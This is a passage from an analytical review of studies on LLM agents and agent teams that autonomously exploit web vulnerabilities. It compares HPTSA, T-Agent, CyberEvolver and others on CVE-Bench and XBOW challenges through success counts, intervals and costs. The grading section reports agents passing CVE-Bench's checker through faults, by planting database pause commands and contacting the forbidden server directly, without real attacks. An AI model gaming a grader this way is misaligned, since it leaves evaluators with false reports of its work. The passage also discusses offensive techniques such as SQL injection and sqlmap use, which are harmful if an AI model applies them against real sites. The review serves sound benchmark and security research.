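| Qwen3-235B | 15.0 / 22.5 | 24.2 / 22.5 | 22.9 / 12.1 |

Without descriptions, T-Agent succeeded on more targets in four attempts than the minimal agent did in 16, with every model, so extra attempts alone did not close the gap. But the lead was only one to three targets out of 40 with three of the models, and six with Kimi-K2.5. Fan and colleagues ran the teams in their default configurations and did not match their token use to the minimal agent's. T-Agent also relies on an SQL injection tool, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its team structure.

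The paper's fairest test of budgets, which involves no team, compares a minimal agent with CyberEvolver, the system that Fan and colleagues built. CyberEvolver starts from the minimal agent and rewrites its instructions, tools and stored knowledge after each failure, keeping several versions as it goes. Within the same limit of 16 attempts, it solved between 25% and 37.5% of the CVE-Bench tasks without descriptions, while the unchanged agent solved between 15% and 20%. It also used 17.5% fewer tokens on average across the models and benchmarks. So a better scaffold can beat a plain loop without using more tokens, at least with these models. The improvement came from learning from failed attempts, which HPTSA's manager is also supposed to do.

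### Handing over work, and the case for breadth

VulnBot's poor results fit the fourth claim, that agents lose information when they pass work on. When a penetration test is divided into phases, each depends on what the previous one found, so a detail missing from a summary can make the later phases fail. HPTSA is less exposed to this problem because its specialists mostly try alternative attacks, though its first SQL run on flusity apparently gained nothing from the runs before it.

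However, Fan and colleagues did not trace VulnBot's failures to its handovers, and a single agent can lose information in much the same way. When its context fills up, its scaffold may replace the record with a summary (compaction), and the model continues from that summary much as a specialist continues from a manager's report. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, used compaction every 100,000 tokens. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* attributed 18% of the failures it examined to forgotten context, such as passwords that an agent had found and then lost. Its remedy, a separate store of facts, would also work for a team.

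A better argument for teams is breadth. Zhu and colleagues expect a branching structure to explore thoroughly. That should matter most when the agent has to search, and the results in the table are consistent with this. T-Agent beat the minimal agent with all four models when neither agent had a description, but with only two of the four when both did.

The critic can answer that breadth does not require several agents. Claude Code could start a second task while the first was running and drop whichever looked less useful, and CHECKMATE's planner listed every available action before choosing one. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.5 looked for new flaws in browsers and other well-defended software, it was limited mainly by trouble judging which leads were worth pursuing and turning them into working exploits, rather than by breadth of search.

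That finding is weaker evidence against teams than it first appears. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a scaffold that could pursue many lines of investigation at once, which already provided the breadth a team is meant to add. Turning a browser crash into a working attack is also very different from exploiting an ordinary web flaw, where most of the work can be finding the right page. Settling the question for web applications would require running the same strong model alone and in a team, with equal tokens and the same tools, on sites where the flaw could be of any type and on any page.

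## How large was the gain in the original experiment?

In the original experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared HPTSA with the lone agent of April 2024 without matching tools or tokens. The lone agent lacked the team's reference documents and scanner, so the results measure the combined effect of all the differences between the two systems. The estimate is very rough because the experiment had only 14 targets.

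### The experiment and its results

Zhu and colleagues ran HPTSA on GPT-4 Turbo and tested it on 14 post-cutoff web vulnerabilities, all of medium severity or higher. Each vulnerability had to have a specific trigger, so that an attack clearly succeeded or failed, and the researchers had to be able to exploit it by hand. They ran copies of the vulnerable programs in a sandbox cut off from real users, then read the trace of each attempt to confirm that the agent had found and exploited the flaw. They do not say whether the people reading the traces knew which system had produced them.

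HPTSA reached a pass at 5 of 42% and a pass at 1 of 18%, which were 2.0 and 4.3 times the scores of a lone agent without a description of the vulnerability. With that description and the address of the vulnerable page, the lone agent's pass at 5 was 1.8 times HPTSA's. The scanners ZAP and Metasploit and the general-purpose agent team MetaGPT exploited none of the vulnerabilities.

The improvement of "up to 4.3×" in the abstract is the gain on pass at 1. On pass at 5, the researchers' main measure, the gain was 2.0×.

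### Why the 2024 figures were higher

The June 2024 preprint of the paper by Zhu and colleagues reported much better results, with a pass at 5 of 53% and a pass at 1 of 33.3%. It reported a gain over the lone agent of 2.7 times on pass at 5 and 4.5 times on pass at 1. It also put the number of vulnerabilities at 15, though its tables list only 14.

A revision that Zhu and colleagues posted in March 2025 already had the lower figures. By then they had replaced two of the listed targets, an SQL injection flaw in WPZest and a code execution flaw in Reportico, with an SQL injection flaw in Dolibarr and a privilege escalation flaw in Zabbix. They had also given the SQL specialist sqlmap, which should have raised the score if it had any effect, and added a rule that they must be able to exploit every flaw by hand.

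The 2026 paper does not mention the earlier figures or explain the drop. It does justify the new rule on the grounds that some flaws are impossible to reproduce once the vulnerable version of a package is no longer officially available. That may be why the two targets were removed.

The change of targets could account for the whole drop in pass at 5. The preprint's score of 53% matches 8 of 15 targets but no whole number out of 14, so its results evidently included a fifteenth target missing from its tables. Three targets were therefore removed from the set and two were added. If the team had exploited two of the three removed targets and neither of the two added, its score would have fallen from 8 of 15 to 6 of 14, or 42.9%.

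The drop in pass at 1 is harder to explain this way. With five attempts per target, 33.3% is 25 successes in 75 runs, while 18% is about 13 in 70. At most 15 of the 25 successes could have come from the three removed targets, so the team would have had to exploit those targets on almost every attempt for their removal to explain the drop.

A simpler explanation is that the 33.3% was a mistake. The preprint's cost section uses a success rate of 18%, dividing $4.39 per run by it to get $24.39 per exploit. The reported 4.5-fold gain over the lone agent also fits 18% better. If HPTSA's pass at 1 was 18%, the lone agent's was 4%, or exactly 3 of 75 runs, whereas 33.3% would put the lone agent at 7.4%, which is not a whole number of runs. The team's success rate per attempt may therefore not have fallen.

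### The counts behind the percentages

Zhu and colleagues publish percentages and ratios but no counts. With so few targets, only a few whole-number counts are consistent with the published figures. The counts in the table are inferred from those figures, assuming five runs on each of the 14 targets, or 70 runs per system.

| System | Targets exploited, of 14 | Exact 95% interval | Successful runs, of 70 |
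|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent with description | 11 | 49–95% | Not stated |
| HPTSA | 6 | 18–71% | 13 |
| HPTSA with the o3 model | 5 | 13–65% | 11 |
| HPTSA without documents | 5 or 3 | 13–65% or 5–51% | 6 |
| HPTSA with one generic agent in place of the specialists | 3 | 5–51% | 6 |
| Lone agent without description | 3 | 5–51% | 3 |
| Specialists called at random | 1 | 0–34% | 1 |
| MetaGPT | 0 | 0–23% | 0 |

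Six of 14 is 42.9% and 13 of 70 is 18.6%, so the researchers seem to have dropped the decimals instead of rounding. Other results support these counts. Calling specialists at random cut pass at 1 by a factor of 13 and pass at 5 by a factor of 6, exactly what a single success would produce. When tested, o3 refused 2.9% of the time, which is 2 of 70.

The gain looks so different on the two measures because pass at 5 depends only on how many targets were exploited at least once in five tries, while pass at 1 also depends on how often the attempts succeeded. The team exploited six targets and the lone agent three, a factor of 2.0. On those targets, the team succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, while the lone agent succeeded once in five tries on each of its three, so the team's success rate was about 2.2 times as high. Multiplying the two factors gives the 4.3-fold gain in pass at 1.

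GPT-4 could exploit 11 of the targets when it had the description. Without it, the lone agent exploited three and the team exploited six, so the team made up three of the eight targets lost without the description.

The lone agent's score varied between experiments, so the size of the gain depends on which score is the baseline. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues found that the lone agent exploited one of 15 targets (7%) without a description. On the team experiment's targets, it exploited three of 14 (21%). HPTSA's 42% was about twice the lone agent's score on the same targets, but six times its April score.

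### What 14 targets can show

The paper reports no error bars. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) left the question about error bars blank in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with the paper, but they also left nearly every other question blank.

The intervals in the table are wide because there were only 14 targets. If those targets were a random sample of web flaws of this kind, the team's true pass at 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 71%, and the lone agent's anywhere from 5% to 51%. These are Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are calculated from the exact probabilities of each count. The more familiar method assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated data that it usually makes the error bars too narrow on small benchmarks. They also consider the Clopper-Pearson method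 too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval. The Wilson intervals, about 21% to 67% for the team and 8% to 48% for the lone agent, still overlap a great deal.

Overlapping intervals do not settle whether one system is better, because both systems attacked the same targets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two systems question by question in such cases, so that difficulty shared by both is not counted as noise.

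The paper does not say which targets the lone agent exploited. In the best case for the team, its six targets include all three of the lone agent's, and the systems differ only on the three that the team alone exploited. If the systems were equally good, each of those three targets would be equally likely to favor either system, and all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. The gain on pass at 5 is therefore not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, whichever targets the lone agent exploited.

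The figures for single runs look stronger, but the runs are not independent. If all 140 were, a gap as wide as 13 successes to 3 would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But an agent that exploits a site once will probably do so again, because the page is easy to find or the flaw is of a type it handles well. Similarly, five failures on alf.io add little evidence beyond the first. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to one question for this reason.

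*Design effect* is the statistician's name for the resulting loss of information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per target and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same target. Zhu and colleagues do not report how HPTSA's 13 successes were spread over its six targets. ρ is about 0.17 if they were spread as evenly as possible and about 0.55 if they were spread as unevenly as possible. The design effect is therefore between 1.7 and 3.2, so the 70 runs give about as much information as 22 to 42 independent runs.

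A comparison that accounts for this takes the number of successes on each target and swaps the two systems' scores at random, target by target. These swaps would produce a gap of ten or more successes between 3% and 25% of the time, depending on which targets the successes were on. The higher success rate per run is therefore decent evidence that the team was better, but it may or may not pass the usual test for statistical significance.

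More targets would have helped far more than more runs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 21% and 43% would require roughly 70 targets. This estimate uses the standard approximation for comparing two proportions, as does *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. Testing both systems on the same targets would reduce the number needed somewhat, but not to 14.

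The scores show that the targets varied widely in difficulty. If every run on every target had an 18% chance of success, five runs would succeed at least once 63% of the time (1 − 0.82^5), well above the 42% that HPTSA achieved. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, allow for differences in difficulty by applying the formula to each problem separately and then averaging the results. If the team could not exploit eight of the targets and exploited each of the other six in 43% of runs, the average would be about 40%, close to the observed 42%. In that case, further attempts by the same team would have added little, because it was already exploiting almost every target it could.

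### What the ablations removed

Zhu and colleagues tested three reduced versions of HPTSA and concluded that the specialists, the documents and the hierarchy are all necessary. "Necessary" is too strong for the specialists and the documents, since HPTSA still exploited some targets when either was removed.

The most striking result came from calling the specialists at random, without the hierarchy. This version apparently succeeded in one run of 70, compared with 13 for the full team and three for the lone agent. The preprint had no such test. The difference between one success and three is too small to prove that uncoordinated specialists are worse than a lone generalist, but they did no better. This is to be expected of agents with narrow instructions, since one that knows only about SQL injection can't exploit a flaw in how a site handles invoices.

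The researchers do not report how many specialists the random version called in each attempt, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 13 to one came from losing good routing, meaning the manager's choice of the right specialist. HPTSA made nine specialist runs in its published attack on flusity-CMS. Nine random picks from six specialists would include any given one about 81% of the time (1 − (5/6)^9), so poor routing alone should not have made success thirteen times rarer. Either the random version made far fewer calls, in which case part of the drop came from less effort, or it also suffered from losing the planner's exploration and the manager's instructions.

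The test also omits the most useful comparison, a program that calls every specialist once in a fixed order. Such a program would need no judgement and would never fail to call the right specialist. If it performed as well as HPTSA, the gain would come from covering all the types of attack, and the manager would be an expensive way to do that.

In another version, the researchers replaced the specialists with a single generic hacking agent but kept the hierarchy above it. It succeeded in about six runs, compared with three for the lone agent, but both exploited three targets. This version therefore kept part of the full team's gain in reliability but did not increase the number of targets exploited. The three extra successes could easily be luck. If the improvement is real, it fits the diagnosis from April, since a supervisor that restarts a stuck agent should help it succeed more often on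 sites it can already exploit. Exploiting new targets seems to have required the specialists or something that came with them.

The specialists came with reference documents, and removing only the documents cut pass at 1 by a factor of 2.1, the same as removing the specialists. HPTSA had ten more successful runs than the lone agent, and it lost seven of them without the documents. The drop without the specialists may therefore be largely due to losing their documents, because the generic agent that replaced them normally had only one book, and the researchers do not say whether they gave it the others.

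The effect of the documents on pass at 5 is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues report that it was 20% lower without them, which does not match a whole number of targets. A fall from six targets to five is 17% in relative terms, and a fall to three is 21 percentage points. The preprint also gives 20%, which is exactly three of its 15 targets, so the figure may have been carried over from there. If the team exploited five targets without the documents, the documents mostly made it more reliable, while the specialists increased the number of targets it could exploit. If it exploited three, the two ablations had the same effect on both measures, and the data cannot distinguish the effect of specialisation from that of the documents.

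None of these tests shows how a lone agent would do with the same help. Zhu and colleagues removed parts from a team built around them, and a system can depend heavily on a component that a different design would not need. A lone agent would have matched the managed generic agent if the documents alone had doubled its successes.

MetaGPT, which also uses a team of agents, scored zero, below the lone agent. This is evidence that using a team is not enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues present the comparison as demonstrating that HPTSA's design is better for security work, but they do not describe the tools, documents or instructions MetaGPT had in the test. If it had none of HPTSA's hacking material, its score reflects that difference at least as much as the linear structure they criticise.

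### Other models in the same team

HPTSA exploited no vulnerabilities when it ran on Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen 2.5 72B, both open-weight models. Llama refused 31% of the time, which accounts for some of its failures. The researchers also saw these models keep repeating the same incorrect approach. The hierarchy of a planner, a manager and six specialists was supposed to prevent a similar problem, but it did not prevent this one. The team structure evidently needs a model capable of using it, at least in the supervising role.

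A stronger model did not help either. With o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it acts, HPTSA had a pass at 5 of 36% and a pass at 1 of 16%. These rates imply five successful targets with o3 against six with the original model, and 11 successful runs against 13, so the two models did about equally well. The appendix gives the shortfall in pass at 5 as 8.6% in one paragraph and 6% in the next.

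It is still surprising that o3 brought no improvement. The researchers read the traces and found that in 30% of attempts, o3 had copied commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the site. The commands pointed to pages that did not exist there, so the site returned "404 Not Found" errors. The same documents had seemed to double GPT-4's success rate, but they hindered o3 in these attempts. The researchers kept the instructions they had written for GPT-4, apart from a change meant to reduce refusals.

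This result can support either side of the argument about teams. Replacing the model may have made no difference because the scaffold mattered so much, or because a scaffold built around GPT-4's weaknesses held back o3, a better model. In the second case, o3 might have done better alone. The researchers did not test a lone o3 agent, which would have been the most informative run to add.

### What an exploit cost

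An average run of HPTSA with GPT-4 cost $4.39. Dividing by the 18% success rate gives $24.4 per successful exploit, 2.8 times the $8.80 that Fang and colleagues calculated for their agent when it had a description of the vulnerability.

The team's extra spending on tokens seems too little to explain why it had four times as many successes. It cost $4.39 per run, about a quarter more than the April agent's $3.52. The comparison is loose, because the April figure comes from different targets and from runs with a description. It also assumes that "run" means a whole attempt by the team. In the flusity trace, Zhu and colleagues use the same word for the work of a single specialist, and that attempt included nine such runs. If $4.39 were the price of one specialist's run, an attempt like that would cost about $40 and a success about $220. However, the cost table is labelled "per run of HPTSA",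 which suggests that $4.39 covers the whole team's attempt.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human expert charging $50 an hour would take an hour and a half to explore a website, costing $75. They conclude that this is 3.1 times the agents' cost of $24.39. The preprint gave the same two figures but described the human cost as "higher, but not dramatically higher".

The earlier wording was better, because the two figures measure different things. The $24.4 is the cost per successful run, and it counts repeated successes on the same site separately, even though an attacker gains little from them. Five runs on each of the 14 targets cost about $307 and broke into six, or $51 for each site breached. If the attacker stopped at the first success on each site, the cost would be between $38 and $40, depending on how the successes were spread. The human would then be about twice as expensive, rather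 than three times.

The $75 for a human tester also rests on a guess at the time needed to explore a site, with no allowance for failure. Nobody asked human testers to attack these 14 targets without descriptions. A tester who succeeded on every site would cost $75 per exploit and would break into eight sites that the team could not, while one who succeeded as often as the team would cost $175 per exploit. The agents' cost estimate also omits labour, since the researchers gathered the documents and adapted the instructions for each vulnerability by hand. They caution that their estimates do not cover the end-to-end cost of a real attack.

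## Do teams win when tested again?

HPTSA beat the lone agent by only three targets in an experiment with 14, so the result needed a larger test. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, March 2025), from the same laboratory, compared T-Agent, a version of the HPTSA design, with two other agents on 40 real web vulnerabilities. Other groups have since rerun T-Agent with newer models and tested their own planner-led teams. In these tests, teams have generally beaten simple single agents, but results against better single agents are mixed.

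### Three agents on CVE-Bench

The researchers started from the CVE entries published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept 40 reproducible flaws in free, open-source web applications. Each has a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Setting up one target and reproducing its exploit typically took 5 to 24 hours of work.

In the original HPTSA experiment, people read each trace to confirm that the agent had exploited the intended flaw. CVE-Bench uses an automatic grader that checks for any of eight outcomes, including reading a protected database table, logging in as the administrator, taking the site offline and making the server contact a forbidden address. Agents get the list of eight outcomes even in the no-description setting. They can succeed through any flaw in the application, including one that the CVE entry does not mention.

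T-Agent's supervisors send tasks to specialists, as in HPTSA, and its SQL specialist has sqlmap. The Cybench agent, a single agent built for the Cybench set of hacking puzzles, runs a simple loop in which it chooses an action, carries it out and updates its memory. AutoGPT, a general-purpose single agent, has a more elaborate loop in which it summarises each result, criticises its own reasoning and plans the next step before it acts. All three ran on GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 iterations per attempt and five attempts per target.

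In the no-description setting, AutoGPT had the highest pass at 5, at 13%, or five targets. The team, T-Agent, lost by at most four targets in this setting, the one the Illinois group had designed it for. For the with-description setting, the paper's introduction gives the best score as 13% and credits it to the team, but the results section gives 25%. Whichever figure is right, T-Agent must have led there, because AutoGPT did worse with descriptions than without them and the Cybench agent exploited only one target.

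AutoGPT did well partly because it found flaws that were easier to exploit than the catalogued ones. In a payroll program, for example, the catalogued flaw is an SQL injection on an inner page, but AutoGPT gained administrator access through a different injection flaw in the login form. AutoGPT did worse when it was given a description of the catalogued flaw, which may be because a description can steer an agent away from such a shortcut and towards a harder flaw. Zhu and colleagues observe that agents often concentrate too much on login forms, which helps only when the form is vulnerable.

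The researchers also credit AutoGPT's self-criticism, which helped it recover from technical errors such as using the wrong port. A single agent was thus doing some of the work that HPTSA gives to a planner and a manager. The Cybench agent had no self-criticism mechanism, and the researchers think that agent's loop is better suited to puzzles with a clear target than to sites an agent has to explore.

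Database access made up 68% of T-Agent's successes without a description and 30% with one, but none of AutoGPT's. The researchers attribute this to sqlmap, which can find an injection flaw and extract the data with little help. The Cybench agent also tried sqlmap on most of the targets and still did badly, so access to the tool was not enough. But if one specialist with one tool produced two-thirds of the team's successes without a description, those successes are little evidence of the other specialists' value.

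A published trace shows how much sqlmap contributed to an attack on a billing system with an SQL injection flaw. The supervisor called the SQL specialist, which soon used sqlmap to confirm where the flaw was. The supervisor then told the specialist to continue without sqlmap, and 12 handmade attempts failed. The specialist went back to sqlmap and extracted the whole database, and a general agent delivered the required table to the grader. The handover between agents worked, but the supervisor's main decision about method, to stop using sqlmap, wasted effort.

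T-Agent was also the most expensive of the three, at an average of $1.7 per task without a description, compared with $0.8 for AutoGPT and $0.6 for the Cybench agent. It read about 627,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as AutoGPT and more than four times as many as the Cybench agent. All three had the same limit of 30 iterations, but one iteration of T-Agent can include a specialist's whole attempt at an attack. AutoGPT was by far the slowest, taking about an hour per task, compared with 19 minutes for T-Agent.

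### Two faults in the grading

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), who include several of CVE-Bench's developers, drew up a checklist for tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They applied it to CVE-Bench in July 2025 and found two ways to pass its automatic grader without a successful attack.

The first fault concerned time-based SQL injection, a method of extracting data that a site never displays. The attacker asks the database to pause if some condition is true, then infers the answer from how long the site takes to respond. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. A command can appear in the log even if the database never ran it, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. The fault inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 40 targets.

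The second fault involved the forbidden address. The agent was supposed to make the vulnerable site contact the server there, but the agent was on the same network as the server and could contact it directly. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing this part of the test in trial runs. After the researchers blocked the shortcut, success rates fell by ten points.

In the CyberEvolver paper, Fan and colleagues estimate that the first correction lowered the best with-description pass at 5 from about 57.5% to 12.5%, and that the second lowered it from 22.5% to 12.5%. These estimates are rough, since the first implies a fall of 45 points and the audit reports only 32.5. Still, 57.5% is 23 targets, and 24 of the applications have both a login page and a separate database. An agent that sent pause commands to every site could have passed on almost all the applications where the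 first fault applied.

The first correction probably lowered the scores of T-Agent and the Cybench agent most, because both relied on sqlmap, which sends timing tests automatically, while none of AutoGPT's successes involved database access. Any agent able to send a web request could have exploited the second fault, so correcting it may have lowered all three scores. Neither correction gives reason to think T-Agent was really better than AutoGPT.

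The first fault may not have affected the original paper's scores. The paper's list of grading steps does not include a search for pause commands, and none of its scores is near 57.5%. The second fault may explain why the paper gives two with-description scores, since 25% and 13% are close to the estimates before and after it was corrected.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark includes the fixes. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex came from version 1.0, so false successes may account for some of it. They also found a third fault, in the targets built on the publishing system WordPress. The grader could record a site's starting state before WordPress had finished setting up its database, then count WordPress's changes as the agent's work. They fixed this before running their tests.

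### T-Agent with newer models

In 2026, Fan and colleagues reran T-Agent and the Cybench agent on version 2.1, with four newer models and a limit of 30 steps per agent. The table gives the percentage of the 40 targets that each system exploited. It also includes their minimal single agent and CyberEvolver, their system that revises its own scaffold.

| Model and setting | Cybench agent, 4 attempts | T-Agent, 4 attempts | Minimal agent, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
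|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no description | 15.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, no description | 22.5 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, no description | 17.5 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, no description | 17.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with description | 12.5 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5, with description | 30.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, with description | 25.0 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
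| Qwen3-235B, with description | 20.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

T-Agent beat the Cybench agent in all eight comparisons, by one to five targets. No single lead is convincing, even the largest, which was 14 targets to nine with Kimi-K2.5. Even if T-Agent exploited the same nine targets as the Cybench agent plus five more, all five differences would favour the same side by luck one time in 16. The consistency across four models is better evidence, although the eight comparisons are not independent, because every model was tested on the same 40 targets in the same two scaffolds.

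Although the step limits were equal, T-Agent used between 26 and 31 times as many tokens as the Cybench agent with the three models for which the paper gives averages. The comparison therefore shows that the team can do more with far more tokens, but not that its design is better.

The minimal agent is a fairer comparison. According to the paper's totals, the minimal agent's 16 attempts without descriptions used from 10% fewer to 29% more tokens than T-Agent's four attempts, depending on the model. The tools were also similar. Every system ran in an environment with sqlmap and other security programs installed, although T-Agent also had the ZAP scanner and functions for reading web pages.

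Without descriptions of the vulnerabilities, T-Agent beat the minimal agent with all four models on a roughly equal budget. With descriptions, the minimal agent won twice, tied once and lost once, while using 22% to 41% fewer tokens. These results are the best evidence so far that a team helps find a flaw, as the Illinois group had argued, and also evidence that this benefit largely disappears once the agent has a description of the flaw.

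CyberEvolver beat T-Agent in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens each time, which complicates the case for teams. It uses only one attacking agent per attempt, and its advantage comes from the changes it makes between attempts. A team is evidently one good way to use a large search budget, but not the only one. However, CyberEvolver led by only one target with Kimi-K2.5, the model with which T-Agent did best in the no-description setting.

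The rerun did not include AutoGPT, the agent that had beaten T-Agent in 2025, but it did test teams on other benchmarks. D-CIPHER, whose planner explores and delegates tasks to an executor, beat a lone agent with all four models on 192 hacking-competition puzzles, by between three and eight percentage points. Only about a tenth of those puzzles concern the web. VulnBot, which is organised as a sequence of phases, lost to a purpose-built single agent with three of the four models. The planner-led designs in this paper thus did better than VulnBot.

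### Specialists built on demand

T-Agent's specialists are fixed in advance, which is a weakness when a flaw fits none of them, as with five of HPTSA's original targets. PenForge, a system from January 2026, builds expert agents during the attack. Fan and colleagues list its published CVE-Bench results as 20.5% at pass@1 and 30% (12 of the 40 targets) at pass@5.

That is well above the best scores from 2025 and similar to T-Agent's with Kimi-K2.5. PenForge's developers tested it under their own settings, so the comparison is not controlled. A fair test would give PenForge and T-Agent the same model and tools, then check whether PenForge's extra successes came from flaws outside T-Agent's specialist classes. If they did not, the benefit would probably come from something else, such as better exploration of the site.

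### A planner without specialists

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the planner itself on 30 of the XBOW web challenges, covering 14 classes of vulnerability. The challenges are public, but XBOW's developers do not publish solutions, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers. The researchers first solved all 30 by hand, which let them see where each agent went wrong.

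The researchers built three designs on GPT-5. In the simplest, one agent called the executor does everything. The second adds an evaluator, which scores the executor's reason for each action and can send a poor one back for revision. The third adds a planner, which receives the results of an initial exploration, names the likely vulnerability and writes an attack plan for the other two agents. Each design attempted every challenge three times, with a limit of 50 steps. The researchers also ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 once per challenge.

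| Design | Solved at least once, of 30 | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 19 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | 19 | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

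All four designs solved 19 challenges. The executor solved only nine when it ran on the older GPT-4.1, so the number solved changed with the model but not with the design. The larger designs were more reliable, though. On the challenges that the designs could solve, 79% of runs succeeded with the executor alone, 88% with the evaluator added, and 93% with the planner as well.

HPTSA's ablation, which replaced the specialists with one generic agent, had shown signs of the same pattern. Bouchari and colleagues also gave their planner no specialists. The two results suggest that planning and supervision mainly make an agent more consistent, and that reaching new targets takes something else, such as specialist knowledge, a better tool or a stronger model.

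The full team also cost a third less per challenge than the executor alone. Most of that saving came from adding the evaluator, and adding the planner cut the cost by only about 8%. All three designs took about 11 steps when they succeeded, so the saving came from failed attempts. The executor alone tended to try plausible but irrelevant ideas until it reached the limit, whereas the full team recognised that its plan was wrong and gave up after about 40 steps. In one failed run, the lone executor found a way past a site's input filter, then abandoned it and used its remaining steps to search image files for the answer. The lone agent of April 2024 instead persisted with one type of attack, but both agents lacked a plan to guide their next steps.

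The equal totals slightly overstate how well the three GPT-5 designs did against Claude Code, because they had three attempts at each challenge and Claude Code had one. An average run of the full team solved 59% of the challenges, compared with 63% for Claude Code's single run. Claude Code used a different model and cost about twice as much, so its higher rate does not show that its scaffold was better. Claude Code can start subagents but rarely did, so it worked mostly as a single agent.

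The failures explain why the designs solved the same number of challenges. The planner named the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the team exploited 19 of those. Three of the other four were cross-site scripting challenges, which required a browser that the agents did not have. Neither the team nor Claude Code recognised the vulnerability in the remaining seven challenges. The planner could not delegate an attack it had not thought of, and HPTSA's manager similarly could not send a specialist to a page that no agent had found.

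### Fifteen systems on similar challenges

*Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a much broader comparison published in April 2026, ran 13 open-source attack systems and two plain coding agents on 22 XBOW challenges, twice each. All 13 attack systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. A success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130.

The two best systems were teams, CTFSOLVER with 88 points and LuaN1aoAgent with 83. Another team, SickHackShark, tied for third with a single agent, XBow-Competition, at 77. The plain coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, had only short instructions and a terminal with standard tools. They scored 72 and 69, beating nine of the 13 purpose-built systems, including several teams. H-Pentest, whose supervisor is meant to rescue a stuck agent, scored 48, and VulnBot scored 27.

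The researchers conclude that single agents outperform most teams. That fairly describes existing systems, but the spread among the teams is more informative than the average. CTFSOLVER and VulnBot are both teams and used the same model, yet their scores differ by 61 points, so being a team cannot explain the difference.

CTFSOLVER uses a similar idea to HPTSA. One agent explores the site and suggests attacks, then several solvers pursue different suggestions at the same time. The solvers are identical, unlike HPTSA's specialised agents, and they barely communicate. When one succeeds, the system can stop the rest. The researchers describe the solving stage as closer to several single agents working in parallel than to close collaboration. Its success supports the argument for breadth, but not the idea that a manager must coordinate the agents continuously.

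LuaN1aoAgent's agents depend on each other, but they share findings through two structured records, one of tasks and one of causes and effects. An agent can look up a confirmed fact there without relying on another agent's summary. This matters most when an attack combines several flaws, because a detail from an early stage may become useful only much later.

The weaker teams lost information or received conflicting advice. In H-Pentest, three planning agents could advise the same executor at once, and the system began compressing its record at just 6,400 tokens, which discarded clues before any agent had used them. CHYing's planner usually offered two options, but the main agent often took the first and left the second unexplored. In a system called sub-agent, the executor told the planner too little about why a task had failed, and the planner then assigned almost the same task again. These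 logs support the critic's claim that handing over work loses information, but also show that the loss depends on the design.

On hard challenges, most teams used fewer tokens per call to the model than single agents did, because the single agents' records kept growing. Dividing the context should produce this saving, which was the teams' one advantage in resource use.

The study is also relevant to HPTSA's reference documents, which had seemed to double its successful runs. When the researchers removed external knowledge from six systems, four scored higher and two scored lower. Cruiser gained the most, rising from 42 to 57, while the two declines were four and six points. Each challenge was run only twice, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In the logs, poorly matched documents had led agents to pursue the wrong vulnerability. HPTSA's developers chose documents by hand for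 each class of flaw, which may have avoided this problem, although o3 still copied unsuitable commands from them.

### When the workers are ordinary programs

In all of these teams, language models both plan the attack and carry out most of it. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built Incalmo for attacks on networks of 22 to 50 machines, where an intruder has to move from one machine to the next. Its language model only chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out using established security tools.

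The researchers replaced these programs with language-model agents in three test networks. The planner failed in every network when they replaced all five programs, but it could succeed in all three when they replaced only one, depending on which one. The planner and the replacement agents all ran on Sonnet 3.5, and each agent had at most ten interactions per task, so a newer model or more interactions might have changed the result.

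A network attack is a long chain of steps, and one unreliable step can ruin everything after it. Attacking a single web flaw takes far fewer steps, so HPTSA's workers do not need to be as reliable. The contrast is still relevant to T-Agent, because its most productive specialist was a language model operating a conventional program. On the billing system, that specialist failed 12 times with attacks it wrote itself, then succeeded when it returned to sqlmap. A planner-led team's success may therefore depend more on the programs its agents can call than on how many agents it has.

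### Why the tests disagree

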